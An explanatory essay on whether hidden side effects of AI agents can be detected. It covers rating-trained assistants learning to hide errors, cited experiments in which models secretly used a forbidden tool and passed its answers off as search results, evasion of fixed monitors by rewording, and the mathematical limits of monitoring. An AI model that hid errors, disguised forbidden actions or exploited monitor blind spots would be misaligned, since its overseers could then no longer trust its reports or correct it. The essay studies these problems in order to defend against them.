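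Greater suspicion can cause the opposite problem. Suppose CUDA is so likely to fail that the assistant should stop after installing the driver. At 90% suspicion, stopping looks worse than an honest failure, so training teaches the assistant to try installing CUDA anyway, just to show that it isn't hiding anything.

In another example, the assistant installs Python and may then install NumPy, a mathematics package. By default, NumPy appears in the log only if its installation fails. Success is worth 5 more than stopping after Python, and failure is worth 1 less. The assistant can also print a confirmation, but the user would rather not see it, so it lowers the value of a success by r. With r = 1 and a 90% chance of success, the best policy is to install NumPy without printing a confirmation. But if the evaluator thinks there is a more than 70% chance that NumPy was installed when it doesn't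 appear in the log, the assistant learns in training not to try installing it, since it gets most of the credit anyway. Below 70%, the assistant learns to print the unwanted confirmation.

### What feedback can't settle

Part of the trouble is that the training program treats the evaluator's judgements as if the evaluator had seen everything. If it were given what the evaluator believed on seeing each log, it could correct for this. Lang and colleagues prove in Theorem 5.1 how far such a correction can go.

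Even unlimited comparisons can't distinguish the true values from values that differ by a change meeting two conditions. The change must average to zero under the evaluator's beliefs for every log, and it must be achievable by changing the rewards of individual states. Lang and colleagues call the set of such changes the ambiguity (ker **B** ∩ im **Γ** in their notation, where **B** is a matrix of the evaluator's beliefs and **Γ** adds up state rewards along an attempt). If the set contains only the zero change, feedback determines everything that matters about the values.

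The ambiguity disappears for NumPy. Only two attempts share a log: installing NumPy quietly and stopping after Python. The program can calculate the value of stopping from other comparisons, then use it to solve for the value of the quiet installation.

The ambiguity remains for CUDA because a successful installation produces the same message whether or not the assistant used the command that would have hidden an error. Suppose the evaluator thinks the assistant used that command in 10% of successes. Adding 9 to the value of those successes and subtracting 1 from the others leaves the average unchanged, since 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 × 1. Every comparison therefore fits the altered values as well as the true ones, but training on the altered values would teach the assistant to use the command that hides errors.

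The plant manager's ratings are ambiguous in a similar way. Suppose the manager thinks the drain is almost certainly sealed and gives each pour a 0.1% chance of contaminating the aquifer. If contamination does harm worth 50, the manager will mark down each pour by 0.05. A manager who cared nothing about the aquifer but found pouring slightly untidy might give the same ratings. If a plumber then discovered that the drain leads to the aquifer and the risk was really 10%, the first manager would now want to haul, while the second would still want to pour.

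In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) develop an approach that could resolve this. They argue that people think in terms of features, such as whether a robot hand has grasped a ball, rather than assigning probabilities to complete sequences of events. In an early experiment, evaluators watching a video sometimes thought a simulated hand was holding a ball when the hand was only in front of it. With information about the evaluators' beliefs, the training program could attribute their praise to grasping instead of to the misleading pose.

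In this approach, the evaluator's rating of an observation o is

G_O(o) = Σ (believed strength of each feature in o) × (value of that feature)

The ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs, across all observations, vary enough to cover the combinations of features that can occur. Some of these observations can be simulated. For example, the manager could rate a mock report of a contaminated well, which would directly reveal the value of −50. The program could then subtract the effect of contamination from the ratings of ordinary pours to learn whether the manager also dislikes pouring for its own sake.

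This is a promising way to learn what people think of harms they can't observe at the time, though it wouldn't reveal where the drain leads. It also requires knowing what the evaluator believes. If the program assumed that the manager put the risk per pour at 1% instead of 0.1%, and had only the ordinary ratings, it might infer a value of −5 for contamination. Lang and colleagues prove that, when there is no ambiguity, sufficiently small errors about beliefs cause only small errors about values, but a tenfold error like this one isn't small.

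Nobody can list a real person's features exactly, so Lang and Forré allow a model to have many more features than the person, provided that a linear translation connects the two in a way that matches the person's beliefs. They suggest building such a model from a large AI model's internal representations. Their paper is purely theoretical, so whether this works in practice is still an open question.

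### An assistant with the same goals

The assistant in the CUDA example hides errors because it learns from ratings. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) examines whether an assistant would still withhold information if it shared the human's goals. In a partially observable assistance game, the human and the AI receive the same reward, but only the human knows what that reward depends on, and each may see only part of the world.

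An assistant that shares the user's goals often has reason to be open. In one game, the assistant installs CUDA with a 50% chance of success, and the user then decides whether to run an experiment. The experiment is worth 1 if CUDA works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log, running it has an expected value of −0.5, so the user should skip it and get 0. The best assistant turns logging on, which raises the expected value to 0.5 because the user can run the experiment only when CUDA works. Emmons and colleagues prove that if the assistant has no private information, some optimal pair of policies includes no action that withholds observations.

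But an assistant with private information may have to withhold some. Suppose a user is choosing from ten versions of CUDA. Only the assistant knows which ones work with the user's other software, and it can't send a message. The best it can do is hide the incompatible versions from the list. Taken alone, this action gives the user less information. But a user who knows that the assistant always hides incompatible versions learns more from the short list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant's overall policy doesn't interfere in this broader sense.

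If people don't respond optimally, an assistant has other reasons to interfere. It might misdescribe the computers available today to learn which type the user prefers and choose better later. Two-way communication removes the need for this. It might also simplify a choice to prevent mistakes. In one example, a user chooses between two command options, one worth nothing and the other worth either 1 or 7. A long manual gives the exact values, while a summary says only which option is better. Under the paper's model of human error, the user gets an average value of 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual.

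Emmons and colleagues also simulated an assistant that could hide some of five products from a shopper. If the assistant knew nothing the shopper didn't, hiding any product lowered the average payoff. The more private information the assistant had, the more products were worth hiding. With a shopper who chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding all but one.

Withholding information doesn't have to mislead anyone. A human who knows the assistant's policy and the rules of the game can form calibrated beliefs, meaning that events given a 70% probability happen 70% of the time. Interference makes the human less certain without biasing their beliefs. In the earlier CUDA example, a user who knew that the assistant always attempts the installation and always hides errors would interpret silence as failure. Their suspicion would be 100%, above the 83% threshold, so hiding errors would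 no longer benefit the assistant.

In practice, people rarely know a trained model's policy, and training keeps changing it. A well-calibrated guess about the policy would be enough, but people usually calibrate their guesses by finding out when they were wrong, and they can't do that when failures are hidden.

### Experiments on trained models

These results describe the behaviour that training favours once it has fully succeeded, so a real model might not come close to it. But Lang and Forré cite several experiments in which the predicted behaviour appeared. In one, a simulated overseer couldn't tell whether an agent had reached a diamond (good) or a ghost (bad), and the agent learned to approach the ghost. In another, a language model changed a file without the evaluator's knowledge so that the model would appear to have completed a checklist.

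The clearest recent evidence comes from Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*. They had three small language models answer questions by searching the web, with access to a forbidden tool that provided the correct answers. One training method rewarded only correct answers. Two others added a monitor, a second language model that read the full record and flagged signs of deception. In each cell, the first figure is how often the model used the forbidden tool, and the second is how often it used the tool and presented the answer as an ordinary search result.

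| Training | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% / 0.1% | 0.9% / 0.1% | 0.1% / 0.0% |
| Reward for correct answers only | 99.7% / 14.6% | 99.9% / 7.4% | 100.0% / 5.2% |
| With a fixed monitor | 48.0% / 25.6% | 97.3% / 48.5% | 24.8% / 1.9% |
| With a monitor that keeps learning | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% |

Forbidden use rose from under 1% to nearly 100% when only the answers counted. That rise is too large to be an accident, but it mainly shows an incentive to cheat, since the tool made the task easier. The fixed monitor is a better test of whether training moves misconduct out of sight. It reduced forbidden use in both 4B models but greatly increased undisclosed forbidden use, much as the meter moved the pours to the other drain. In Qwen3 8B, both fell. The evidence for displacement is suggestive but mixed.

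The paper also says that rewarding task success pushed deception to nearly 100% in every task, but its own results don't support this. In a role-playing task, where the model could admit or conceal a mistake or a bad motive, this training reduced deception by Qwen3 8B from 69.0% to 30.9%. In an online shopping task, it reduced Gemma's use of restricted tools from 5.17 to 1.02 times per episode. That drop may only mean that Gemma cheated more efficiently, since it never succeeded without those tools, before or after training.

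Other studies disagree about how much training matters. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared Llama-3-8b before and after RLHF. The share of cases in which the model made a positive claim rose from 11.8% to 67.9% when the truth was unfavourable, and from 20.9% to 84.5% when the truth was unknown. The second result is especially relevant to unobserved side effects, because it suggests that a model trained this way might tell people the aquifer was fine when it did not know.

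*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) found no such jump. Before any additional training, the model deceived in 51% of cases where the situation gave it a reason to. Neither rewarding outcomes nor rewarding according to a deception score clearly increased this rate, although some estimates were up to 8 percentage points higher. The 95% confidence interval for the original rate is 44% to 58%, so the study could easily have missed a modest increase. The training was also limited in scale. Still, the 51% starting rate shows that researchers can't attribute deception to a form of training unless they measure it beforehand.

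Results also depend on how researchers measure deception. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) compared five measures with human judgements. Counting false statements had a correlation of 0.609, while belief misalignment, which concerns the beliefs people are left with after the conversation, reached 0.788. Counting false statements probably did worse because it misses deception such as redirecting an error message, which involves no false statement.

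### Training a monitor alongside the agent

In the web-search task, the monitor that kept learning eliminated forbidden use of the tool in all three models, even though the models had already learned to cheat. Correct answers obtained without the tool rose from between 15.8% and 33.2% before any training to between 38.2% and 47.4%. Li and colleagues explain that a fixed monitor does worse because the agent keeps trying new wordings. Deception falls at first, but once a wording gets past the monitor, it earns a reward, and training quickly makes it common.

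Their method is a game with three participants. The agent does the task, the monitor reads the full record and writes a critique, and a fixed verifier V scores the critique. The agent's payoff is

R_obs − λV

where R_obs is its ordinary reward and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A perfect verifier would give the monitor +c for correctly exposing deception, 0 for correctly reporting none, and −c for anything else, including unsupported accusations. Li and colleagues prove that if λ is large enough for the expected penalty to exceed whatever the agent gains by misleading the evaluator, then in every equilibrium the monitor is accurate and the agent doesn't deceive. They assume that one of the truly best policies is honest.

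A correct report of no deception should score c more than a false accusation, so it still scores higher if verifier errors shift each score by less than c/2. The measured error was between 0.18c and 0.49c, depending on the verifier model. But these are averages, and the theorem requires the limit to hold in every case, so an agent might still find cases where the verifier performs badly. A simple check that quoted evidence appears in the record was essential. Without it, the verifier approved about half of the invalid critiques, and the agent kept using the forbidden tool almost every time.

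A less capable monitor can also work. When a 3B model monitored Qwen3 8B, forbidden use still fell to zero. This is encouraging for anyone overseeing systems more capable than their monitors, though all the models in these experiments were small.

The method covers harm that the evaluator misses but that appears in the record, such as a redirected error message. It helps much less with harm that leaves no trace there. If a monitor at the plant guessed correctly that the drain led to the aquifer, it couldn't quote any evidence from the agent's log. The verifier would reject the accusation as unsupported, and the monitor would learn not to make it again.

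## Which hidden harms can be detected at all?

The plant agent's log is the same whether or not solvent reaches the aquifer, so a monitor that reads only the log can't detect whether it did. A simple inequality from statistics extends this limit to cases where the evidence is weak rather than absent, and applies to every possible test.

Take two worlds, one harmless and one harmful. P₀(o) is the probability of observing o in the harmless world, and P₁(o) is its probability in the harmful one. The total variation distance between the worlds is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set A of observations:

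TV = max over A of |P₁(A) − P₀(A)| = ½ × Σₒ |P₁(o) − P₀(o)|

The distance is 0 if both worlds produce every observation equally often, and 1 if no observation can occur in both.

A test raises the alarm for some set A of observations and stays silent for the rest. Its false-alarm rate is P₀(A) and its miss rate is 1 − P₁(A), so

false-alarm rate + miss rate = 1 − (P₁(A) − P₀(A)) ≥ 1 − TV

A test that tosses a coin in doubtful cases is an average of deterministic tests, so the same limit applies. The best test raises the alarm for every observation that is more probable in the harmful world, and it reaches the limit.

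For the first year at the plant, the distance between what the manager would observe with a clean aquifer and with a contaminated one is zero. The two error rates of any test therefore add up to at least 1, which is no better than guessing. After a year, the manager can sample the well. Suppose the solvent spreads patchily, so a sample from a contaminated aquifer tests positive only 12% of the time, compared with 2% for a clean one. The distance is then 0.10, and the error rates add up to at least 0.90.

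| Rule | False alarms | Misses | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never raise the alarm | 0% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Raise it at random, 30% of the time | 30% | 70% | 1.00 |
| Raise it if the sample is positive | 2% | 88% | 0.90 |
| Raise it if the sample is negative | 98% | 12% | 1.10 |

For an off-sensor effect, the distance stays zero however long the agent waits. For a delayed effect, it is zero until some later date. For a diffuse effect, it is small in each case. In the Polish colonoscopy data, the share of procedures with a finding fell by 6 percentage points, so the distance for one procedure is 0.06, and the false-positive and false-negative rates of any test based on one procedure add up to at least 0.94. A later section covers how many cases are needed to reduce these errors.

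The limit applies only to detection. A chemist can still predict how risky a pour is, but during the first year nobody can tell which pours did damage.

### Better monitors and better evidence

A more capable monitor faces the same limit if it has the same evidence. This is because processing the data never increases such distances, which Scarlett lists as one of their basic properties in *Lower Bounds for Estimation and Learning*. Even an AI that knows everything about solvents does no better than 0.90 if it receives only one "positive" or "negative" result from the well.

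Reading the agent's internal states doesn't help either if the agent hasn't seen the fact that makes its action harmful. For *The Agent Knew*, Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) built pairs of office tasks that differ in one fact, such as whether the agent may use a certain key. They trained monitors to predict unauthorised actions from the agent's activations, the numbers a neural network computes as it works. Until the agent comes across the fact, its activations have the same distribution in both versions of the task, so no monitor can beat chance. Guessing would rank a violation above a harmless case 50% of the time. The monitors did so 48% to 51% of the time for violations committed before the agent saw the fact, and 77% to 95% of the time for later ones.

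They conclude that the fact has to come through a second channel before the agent acts. In one experiment, three models continued 99 airline customer-service conversations from the point just before another agent had made a change that the airline's policy forbade. The models made the forbidden change in 40%, 15% and 6% of cases. When the record also contained a question about whether the change was allowed, and the truthful answer "no", two of the models never made the change and the third did so once. But agents don't reliably check for themselves. In separate runs, one model had never opened the booking in two thirds of its forbidden cancellations. At the plant, somebody would have to open the building plans to find out where the drain leads.

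If a monitor's observations don't depend on chance, the limit becomes all or nothing. *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation-Obligation Coupling* (2026) proves that if a state with some property and a state without it look the same to a monitor, the monitor can't both catch every case and avoid every false alarm. (Feedback was ambiguous in the last section for a similar reason.)

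*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) applies the idea to groups of monitors. Each monitor sorts situations into classes whose members it can't tell apart. Adding a monitor lets the group distinguish more only if it separates two situations that no existing monitor separates. Ten more cameras pointed at the tank would add nothing, while a cheap sensor in the well might add a lot. Mahran also points out that a pass from a monitor too coarse for its job looks exactly like a pass from an adequate one.

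Comparing two instruments can help even if neither reveals much alone. Suppose wash water flows through a pipe to a treatment works, the weekly volume varies evenly between 900 and 1,100 litres, and a crack in the pipe loses 5 litres a week. The meter at the start of the pipe reads the same with or without the crack. For the meter at the end, the distance between one week's reading with the crack and without it is only 0.025, because the loss is small compared with the ordinary variation. But if both meters are exact, subtracting one reading from the other reveals the crack every time. Mahran's result, which covers agents that control one of their monitors, such as their own written reasoning, also requires somebody to compare the channels. The agent can then hide only what the channels outside its influence fail to distinguish.

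### Faults that must eventually show

A side effect may leave no evidence today but change what happens later. In 1995, Meera Sampath and colleagues introduced diagnosability, a way to determine in advance whether a hidden fault must eventually show. They described a system, such as a building's heating, as an automaton, which is a set of states and the events that lead from one to another. An observer sees only some of the events.

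*Revisiting delayed strong detectability of discrete-event systems* (2019) calls a system diagnosable if there is a number K such that, once a fault has happened and at least K more events have followed, every possible sequence of events that produces the same observations also contains a fault. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, proves that a version of this condition holds exactly when someone could build a diagnoser, a program that reads the observations, raises an alarm within a fixed delay of every fault, and never raises a false alarm.

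In a small automaton that models the plant, the manager receives a report every six months, and a leak is a hidden event that can happen between reports.

| State | What happens | Next state | Report without a well sensor | Report with a well sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Six months pass | Clean | "OK" | "OK" |
| Clean | Solvent leaks | Soil | None | None |
| Soil | Six months pass | Well | "OK" | "OK" |
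| Well | Six months pass | Well | "OK" | "Solvent" |

The standard test runs two copies of the automaton side by side. Both must produce the same reports, but only one may leak. Without the well sensor, the test goes like this:

1. Both copies start in Clean.
2. One copy leaks, so the pair is now (Soil, Clean).
3. Both report "OK", and the pair moves to (Well, Clean).
4. Both report "OK" again, and the pair stays at (Well, Clean).

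Because the last step can repeat forever, there are two endless runs, one with a leak and one without, in which the manager receives the same reports. No diagnoser can exist, however long the manager waits.

With the well sensor, the pair gets stuck at step 4, because one copy has to report "Solvent" and the other "OK". No clean run matches the leaking one past that point, so the system is diagnosable and every leak shows by the second report. Other sensors give different verdicts:

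| Added sensor | Can the leaking and clean copies keep matching? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Second gauge on the tank | Yes, forever | Not diagnosable |
| Probe in the soil under the drain | No | Every leak shows in the next report |
| Sensor in the well | No | Every leak shows by the second report |
| Sensor in the well that sometimes misses solvent | Yes, if it keeps missing | Not diagnosable |

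The last row shows how strict the definition is. If the sensor had an independent 12% chance of detecting the solvent in each report, a contaminated well would have less than a 1% chance of going undetected through 40 reports. But the definition ignores probabilities, so a single possible run in which the sensor never detects the solvent makes the system undiagnosable. For noisy sensors, the two-world bound is usually more informative.

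The test takes little computation. According to *Estimation and Verification of Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems* (2019), the paired system grows only with the square of the original, so a plant with 1,000 states gives about a million pairs. But standard versions of the test assume that the system never stops and that it can't go on forever without producing an observation, as *A unified concurrent-composition method to state/event inference and concealment in discrete-event systems* (2021) explains. The definition of diagnosability also has a gap if the system can stop. If the plant always closed the day after a leak and the reports ended, no run would contain many events after the leak, so the system would count as diagnosable even though nobody would ever find out about the leak.

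### Silence, timing and late results

An observer can detect some faults without a sensor designed for them. In one of Bollig's examples, a system sends a regular signal at every step except the one at which the fault occurs. The observer can't see the fault but notices the missing signal. In an example from *A State Class Construction for Computing the Intersection of Time Petri Nets* (2019), event a is always followed by event b, with or without a fault, and only the time at which b happens shows whether the fault occurred. At the plant, a load might drain faster into loose gravel than into a sealed pit, and a log with times to the minute could then show where the drain leads.

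Even if a harm is certain to be detected, there may be no limit on how long detection takes. Suppose solvent from every leak eventually reaches the well, but may take any number of years. A clean reading then never rules out a leak, because the solvent may still be on its way. Bollig describes a system like this, in which the observer always learns of the fault eventually, but no fixed waiting time is long enough to guarantee it.

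Late lab results are easier to deal with if the delay has a known limit. *Fault Diagnosis and Prognosis in Partially-Observed Discrete Event Systems with Delayed Observations* (2026) adds the delay to the states that the diagnoser tracks, and the analysis is about as complex as with prompt observations.

### Choosing the sensors

Designers usually want the cheapest set of sensors that makes a system diagnosable. With 20 possible sensors, there are about a million sets, which may be too many to test. For systems with clocks, *Dynamic Observers for Fault Diagnosis of Timed Systems* (2010) proves that finding the smallest sufficient set is PSPACE-complete, like some of the planning problems described earlier.

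Sensors don't have to run all the time. *Fault Diagnosis with Dynamic Observers* (2010) reviews work on observers that switch a sensor on only when an earlier observation makes it useful. The plant could start sampling the well about a year after the first pour, since earlier samples would contain no information about the plant's drain. An early sample would still be useful as a baseline.

These methods can only select from the sensors and faults that somebody put in the model. If the automaton has no Soil or Well state, the smallest sufficient set of sensors is empty.

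### Disturbances that cancel out on the gauge

Control engineers ask a similar question about quantities that change continuously, such as pressure or speed. A disturbance may affect several of them at once, and its effects on the measured ones may cancel out.

Suppose the drain leads to a lined pit. A gauge measures m, how far the water is above its normal level. The hidden quantity h is the damage to the lining. Each week an unrecorded discharge u raises the water level and, in suitable units, does the same amount of damage, while water escapes through the damaged lining:

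m′ = m + u − 0.1h

h′ = h + u

Here m′ and h′ are the values a week later. If h starts at 1 and the discharge each week is exactly 0.1h, the inflow balances the leak, and the gauge stays at zero even though it is working perfectly. Meanwhile, the damage grows by 10% a week, and after a year it is 142 times as large.

The growth factor, 1.1, is an invariant zero of the system. For linear systems like this one, *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2012) proves that disturbances invisible to every possible monitor of the outputs exist exactly when the system has invariant zeros. If the factor were 0.9, the hidden damage would fade away by itself. *Cyber-Physical Security of Vehicles* (2024), which studies attacks on a car's sideways motion, uses "disruptive" only for cases where the hidden part grows. It also explains that an attacker can't use this method on a "strongly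 observable" system, which has no invariant zeros. A sensor that measured h would make the pit strongly observable, because the discharge could no longer change the damage without changing a reading.

Both papers are about deliberate attacks, but the mathematics is the same whether or not anyone intends harm. An agent that controls the discharge and earns a reward for keeping the gauge steady might learn this pattern by trial and error.

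Identifying the source of a disturbance requires stronger conditions than detecting it. The 2012 paper proves that up to k responsible inputs can be identified only if no disturbance through up to 2k inputs leaves the outputs unchanged. Suppose, for example, that a discharge through drain A and a discharge through drain B would produce the same readings. Subtracting one from the other gives a disturbance that uses both drains and has no effect on the gauges. A plant's operators could therefore detect any discharge through a single drain without knowing which drain to close.

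### Rules that no finite record can settle

Even an observer who sees everything may be unable to tell whether an agent has broken a rule. "Never pour solvent down the drain" is a safety property, meaning that something bad never happens. If the agent breaks it, a finite record shows the violation, and nothing the agent does later can undo it. "Clean up every spill eventually" is a liveness property, meaning that something good eventually happens. No finite record can prove a violation of this rule, because the agent might still clean up the spill later.

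Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining liveness*, proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, the rule "keep the drain locked until an inspector approves it, which must happen eventually" has both parts. The safety part is that nobody unlocks the drain before approval, and a camera could catch a violation. The liveness part is that approval eventually comes, and a camera can't catch a violation of this because approval could always come later. Changing "eventually" to "within 30 days" makes the whole rule a safety property, but it also penalizes an inspector who comes on day 31.

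*The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) describes guarantee properties, which are rules that a finite record can always confirm when they are true. An example is "Somebody tests the well at least once", which the first test confirms.

Pnueli and Zaks introduced monitorability in 2006 to describe when monitoring is worthwhile. A property is monitorable after a given record if some continuation of that record would settle whether the property is true. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019) points out that people use the word in two ways. The stricter definition requires that a verdict still be possible after every record, while the looser one requires only that some record would give a verdict.

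Suppose the rule is "test the well in the second week, or else keep testing it again and again forever". A test in the second week proves the rule was satisfied, so the rule is monitorable in the looser sense. If that week passes without a test, no later record can prove or disprove it, so the rule fails the stricter definition. Bollig calls such a record "ugly", and an operator who reaches one may as well switch off the monitor.

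Monitorability guarantees little, because even on the stricter reading a verdict only has to remain possible. It also depends on what the monitor observes. "The aquifer never becomes contaminated" is a safety property, so an observer with a perfect view of the aquifer could report any violation at once. Without a well sensor, however, the manager receives the same reports whether or not the aquifer is contaminated, so no record will ever be enough for a verdict. Adding a deadline therefore helps with rules that say "eventually", but the manager can detect contamination only with a new source of information.

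### When the list of worlds is incomplete

The tests for diagnosability and invariant zeros require a model of everything the system can do. No such model exists for an AI agent on the open internet or an old drain in unknown ground.

The impossibility results hold even when the model omits possible worlds, because two worlds that produce the same observations still do so after a third is added. But a single omitted world can invalidate a guarantee that a harm is detectable. The automaton with the well sensor is diagnosable only because it includes no neighbour whose own leak could reach the well and no layer of clay that could steer the solvent around it.

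Inferring a hidden event always requires some assumption about what the event does or doesn't cause. Bollig notes that classical monitoring treats every sequence of events as possible, but its observer sees everything. When faults are hidden, the same approach makes them impossible to detect. For example, deleting the leak from any run gives another possible run with the same observations, so the observer can't tell whether there was a leak.

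People can check part of the model while the system runs. Formal guarantees hold only relative to a model, so *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) develops monitors that test whether the model still fits. If the model predicted that 2% of samples from the clean well would test positive and the true rate was 6%, such a monitor should eventually detect the difference. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) presents a way to learn the model from data and guarantees that the resulting monitor converges to an ideal one. Both approaches seem worth using, but neither can reveal an omission that doesn't affect the data, such as a missing aquifer during the plant's first year.

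Computability is another obstacle. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent could ever stop being corrigible (accepting correction and shutdown). The proof uses the halting problem, the fact that no general method can determine whether a program will finish. An agent could run an arbitrary program and misbehave only if that program finished. The question is decidable if it is limited to a fixed number of steps.

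*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) examines what a gatekeeper can confirm about a program before letting it run. Any rule about visible behaviour that permits some programs and forbids others must either permit or forbid a program that never does anything visible. No procedure can confirm every program in the same category as that silent program without making mistakes. If the rule permits silence, a gatekeeper that makes no mistakes will fail to certify some safe programs, because a program that has done nothing for a million steps might still act on the next one. If the rule requires a visible act, such as filing a report, the gatekeeper can't confirm every violation. With a limit on computing time, every such question becomes decidable, but no checker is both fast and always right. The paper makes no claim about how often real agents fail.

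These two results are correct, but they matter less for unobserved side effects than they may appear to, because they concern agents whose behaviour is hard to predict even with the complete code. The plant agent's behaviour is easy to predict, since it pours one load a week. A gatekeeper could verify that it will always do this and still not know whether the pours were doing harm.

### What a guarantee can promise

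Some useful guarantees about hidden harm are possible, but each holds only for a particular model, set of sensors and time limit. For the plant, a guarantee might say that if solvent moves only in the ways the model allows and the well sensor works, every leak will cause an alarm by the second half-yearly report, with no false alarms. With a noisy sensor, the guarantee would give error rates instead, and the two-world bound limits how low those rates can be.

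The time limit also determines what an "OK" report rules out. If the second report after the first pour reads "OK", the manager can rule out a leak from before the previous report, but not one from the past six months. An agent that pours weekly may have made 26 more pours in those six months, and the guarantee doesn't cover any of them yet.

It is easier to guarantee that the agent won't pour than to guarantee that contamination will be detected, because the plant can observe the pour. A program could hold every command to open the drain until someone approves it. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026), which connects different kinds of monitor to AI agents, makes clear that this kind of prevention depends on the boundary where the monitor sits. Nobody would need to measure the aquifer, but every route to the drain would have to pass through the program. The safeguard would fail if the agent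 could move a hose from the tank to an open grate, or if the plans omitted a second drain.

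## How much data and time detection takes

A sensor that responds to a harm makes detection possible, but one reading may not be enough. At the plant, a sample from the well tests positive 12% of the time if the aquifer is contaminated and 2% of the time if it is clean, so one sample reveals little. Suppose the manager takes 50 samples from different parts of the aquifer and raises the alarm if at least three are positive. There is then an 8% chance of a false alarm if the aquifer is clean and a 5% chance of missing the contamination if it is not. This works only if the samples are independent, since 50 samples from the same spot might provide little more information than one.

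### When no harm has turned up yet

Suppose the manager wants to know whether the risk from a pour is below 2%, the point at which pouring and hauling are equally good. Assume for now that someone can check each load separately and that all n loads so far were harmless. If each load has a risk p, the probability of n harmless loads in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

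(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Getting the limit down to 2% takes about 150 harmless loads. At one load a week, that is nearly three years of pours, plus another year to get the last result. If one load turns out to be harmful, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and the manager needs about 237 loads to get it down to 2%.

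Pouring solvent to find out whether pouring is safe could also do a lot of damage. If the true risk is 10%, the first harmful load will on average be the tenth. The result arrives a year later, after another 52 pours. By then, the pours have caused about six contaminations and a total harm of about 310, while saving 62 in haulage. It would be much better to test with a harmless dye.

*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug researchers use the rule of three when a trial finds no cases of a suspected side effect. They can also apply it to subgroups, but the limits are looser. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has liver failure, the upper limit on its rate is 0.1%. If only 150 of them are over 80, the limit for that age group is 2%. These are limits rather than estimates, and they can be far above the true rate. If nobody in a trial of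 300 people has liver failure or is struck by lightning, the limit is 1% for both, although lightning strikes are much rarer than that.

The same arithmetic applies to tests of AI agents. An agent that made no unauthorised writes in all 201 tasks of SABENCH, the office benchmark, could still make them in 1.5% of similar tasks. At that rate, a million such tasks would include 15,000 runs with an unauthorised write.

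*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends two questions about any study that found no harm: how thoroughly did the researchers look, and how many patients did they follow for how long? Thoroughness can matter as much as numbers. If a check detects a harm with probability s and never gives a false alarm, the upper limit is about

3 ÷ (s × n)

With s = 12%, the manager needs 1,250 loads without a positive result to lower the limit to 2%, which takes 24 years. As s approaches zero, the required number of loads grows indefinitely.

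### Driverless cars before and after release

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

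Measuring the death rate takes more data than showing that it is below a limit. To estimate the rate to within 20%, researchers need to observe (1.96 ÷ 0.2)² = 96 deaths. At the human rate, that takes 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same hundred cars, and longer if the cars are safer. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before the public started using the cars. Google's fleet had driven only about 1.3 million miles autonomously by then.

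Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports about 3 crashes with serious injuries or deaths, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. That difference is far too large to be due to chance. But Waymo still doesn't compare deaths separately, because its cars haven't driven enough miles to detect a difference.

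Results for a single city take longer. Waymo (2026) estimates that human drivers would have had about 1.2 serious crashes over the first 5.4 million miles its cars drove in Atlanta. Waymo's cars had none, but cars exactly as dangerous as human drivers would also have had none 30% of the time. The same miles were enough to show a clear reduction in injury crashes of any severity, because those are much more common.

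An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by US insurers, supports the overall result. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of all kinds and 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. In Austin the crash rate was 4% higher, but the sample there was small.

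Such a comparison also needs equally thorough checks on both sides. Waymo has to report even minor contact, whereas US government estimates suggest that the police never hear about 32% of injury crashes involving human drivers. Waymo corrects for these unreported crashes in its figures for all injuries but not in those for serious injuries, so the serious-injury comparison probably makes its cars look slightly worse than they are.

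Kalra and Paddock were right that the evidence would come too late for a decision about release, since Waymo collected its miles by running a taxi service. Those miles provided evidence because a serious crash is hard to miss. If driverless cars lead people to walk less, that side effect won't appear in crash reports.

### Detecting a small change in many people

Diffuse harms require a comparison between groups. Let σ² be the variance of the outcome from person to person, and let δ be the difference that researchers want to detect. With n people in each group, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(2σ²/n). To have an 80% chance of finding the effect with the usual 5% significance test, the researchers need δ to be about 2.8 standard errors. Solving for n gives

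n ≈ 16σ²/δ²

Halving the effect therefore quadruples the number of people needed to detect it. The table shows the numbers for an illness that normally affects 1% of people in a year.

| Rate with the AI system | People in each group | Extra cases per million users |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2,400 | 10,000 |
| 1.1% | 166,000 | 1,000 |
| 1.01% | 16 million | 100 |

The smallest effect still matters if many people use the system. With a billion users, it means 100,000 extra cases a year.

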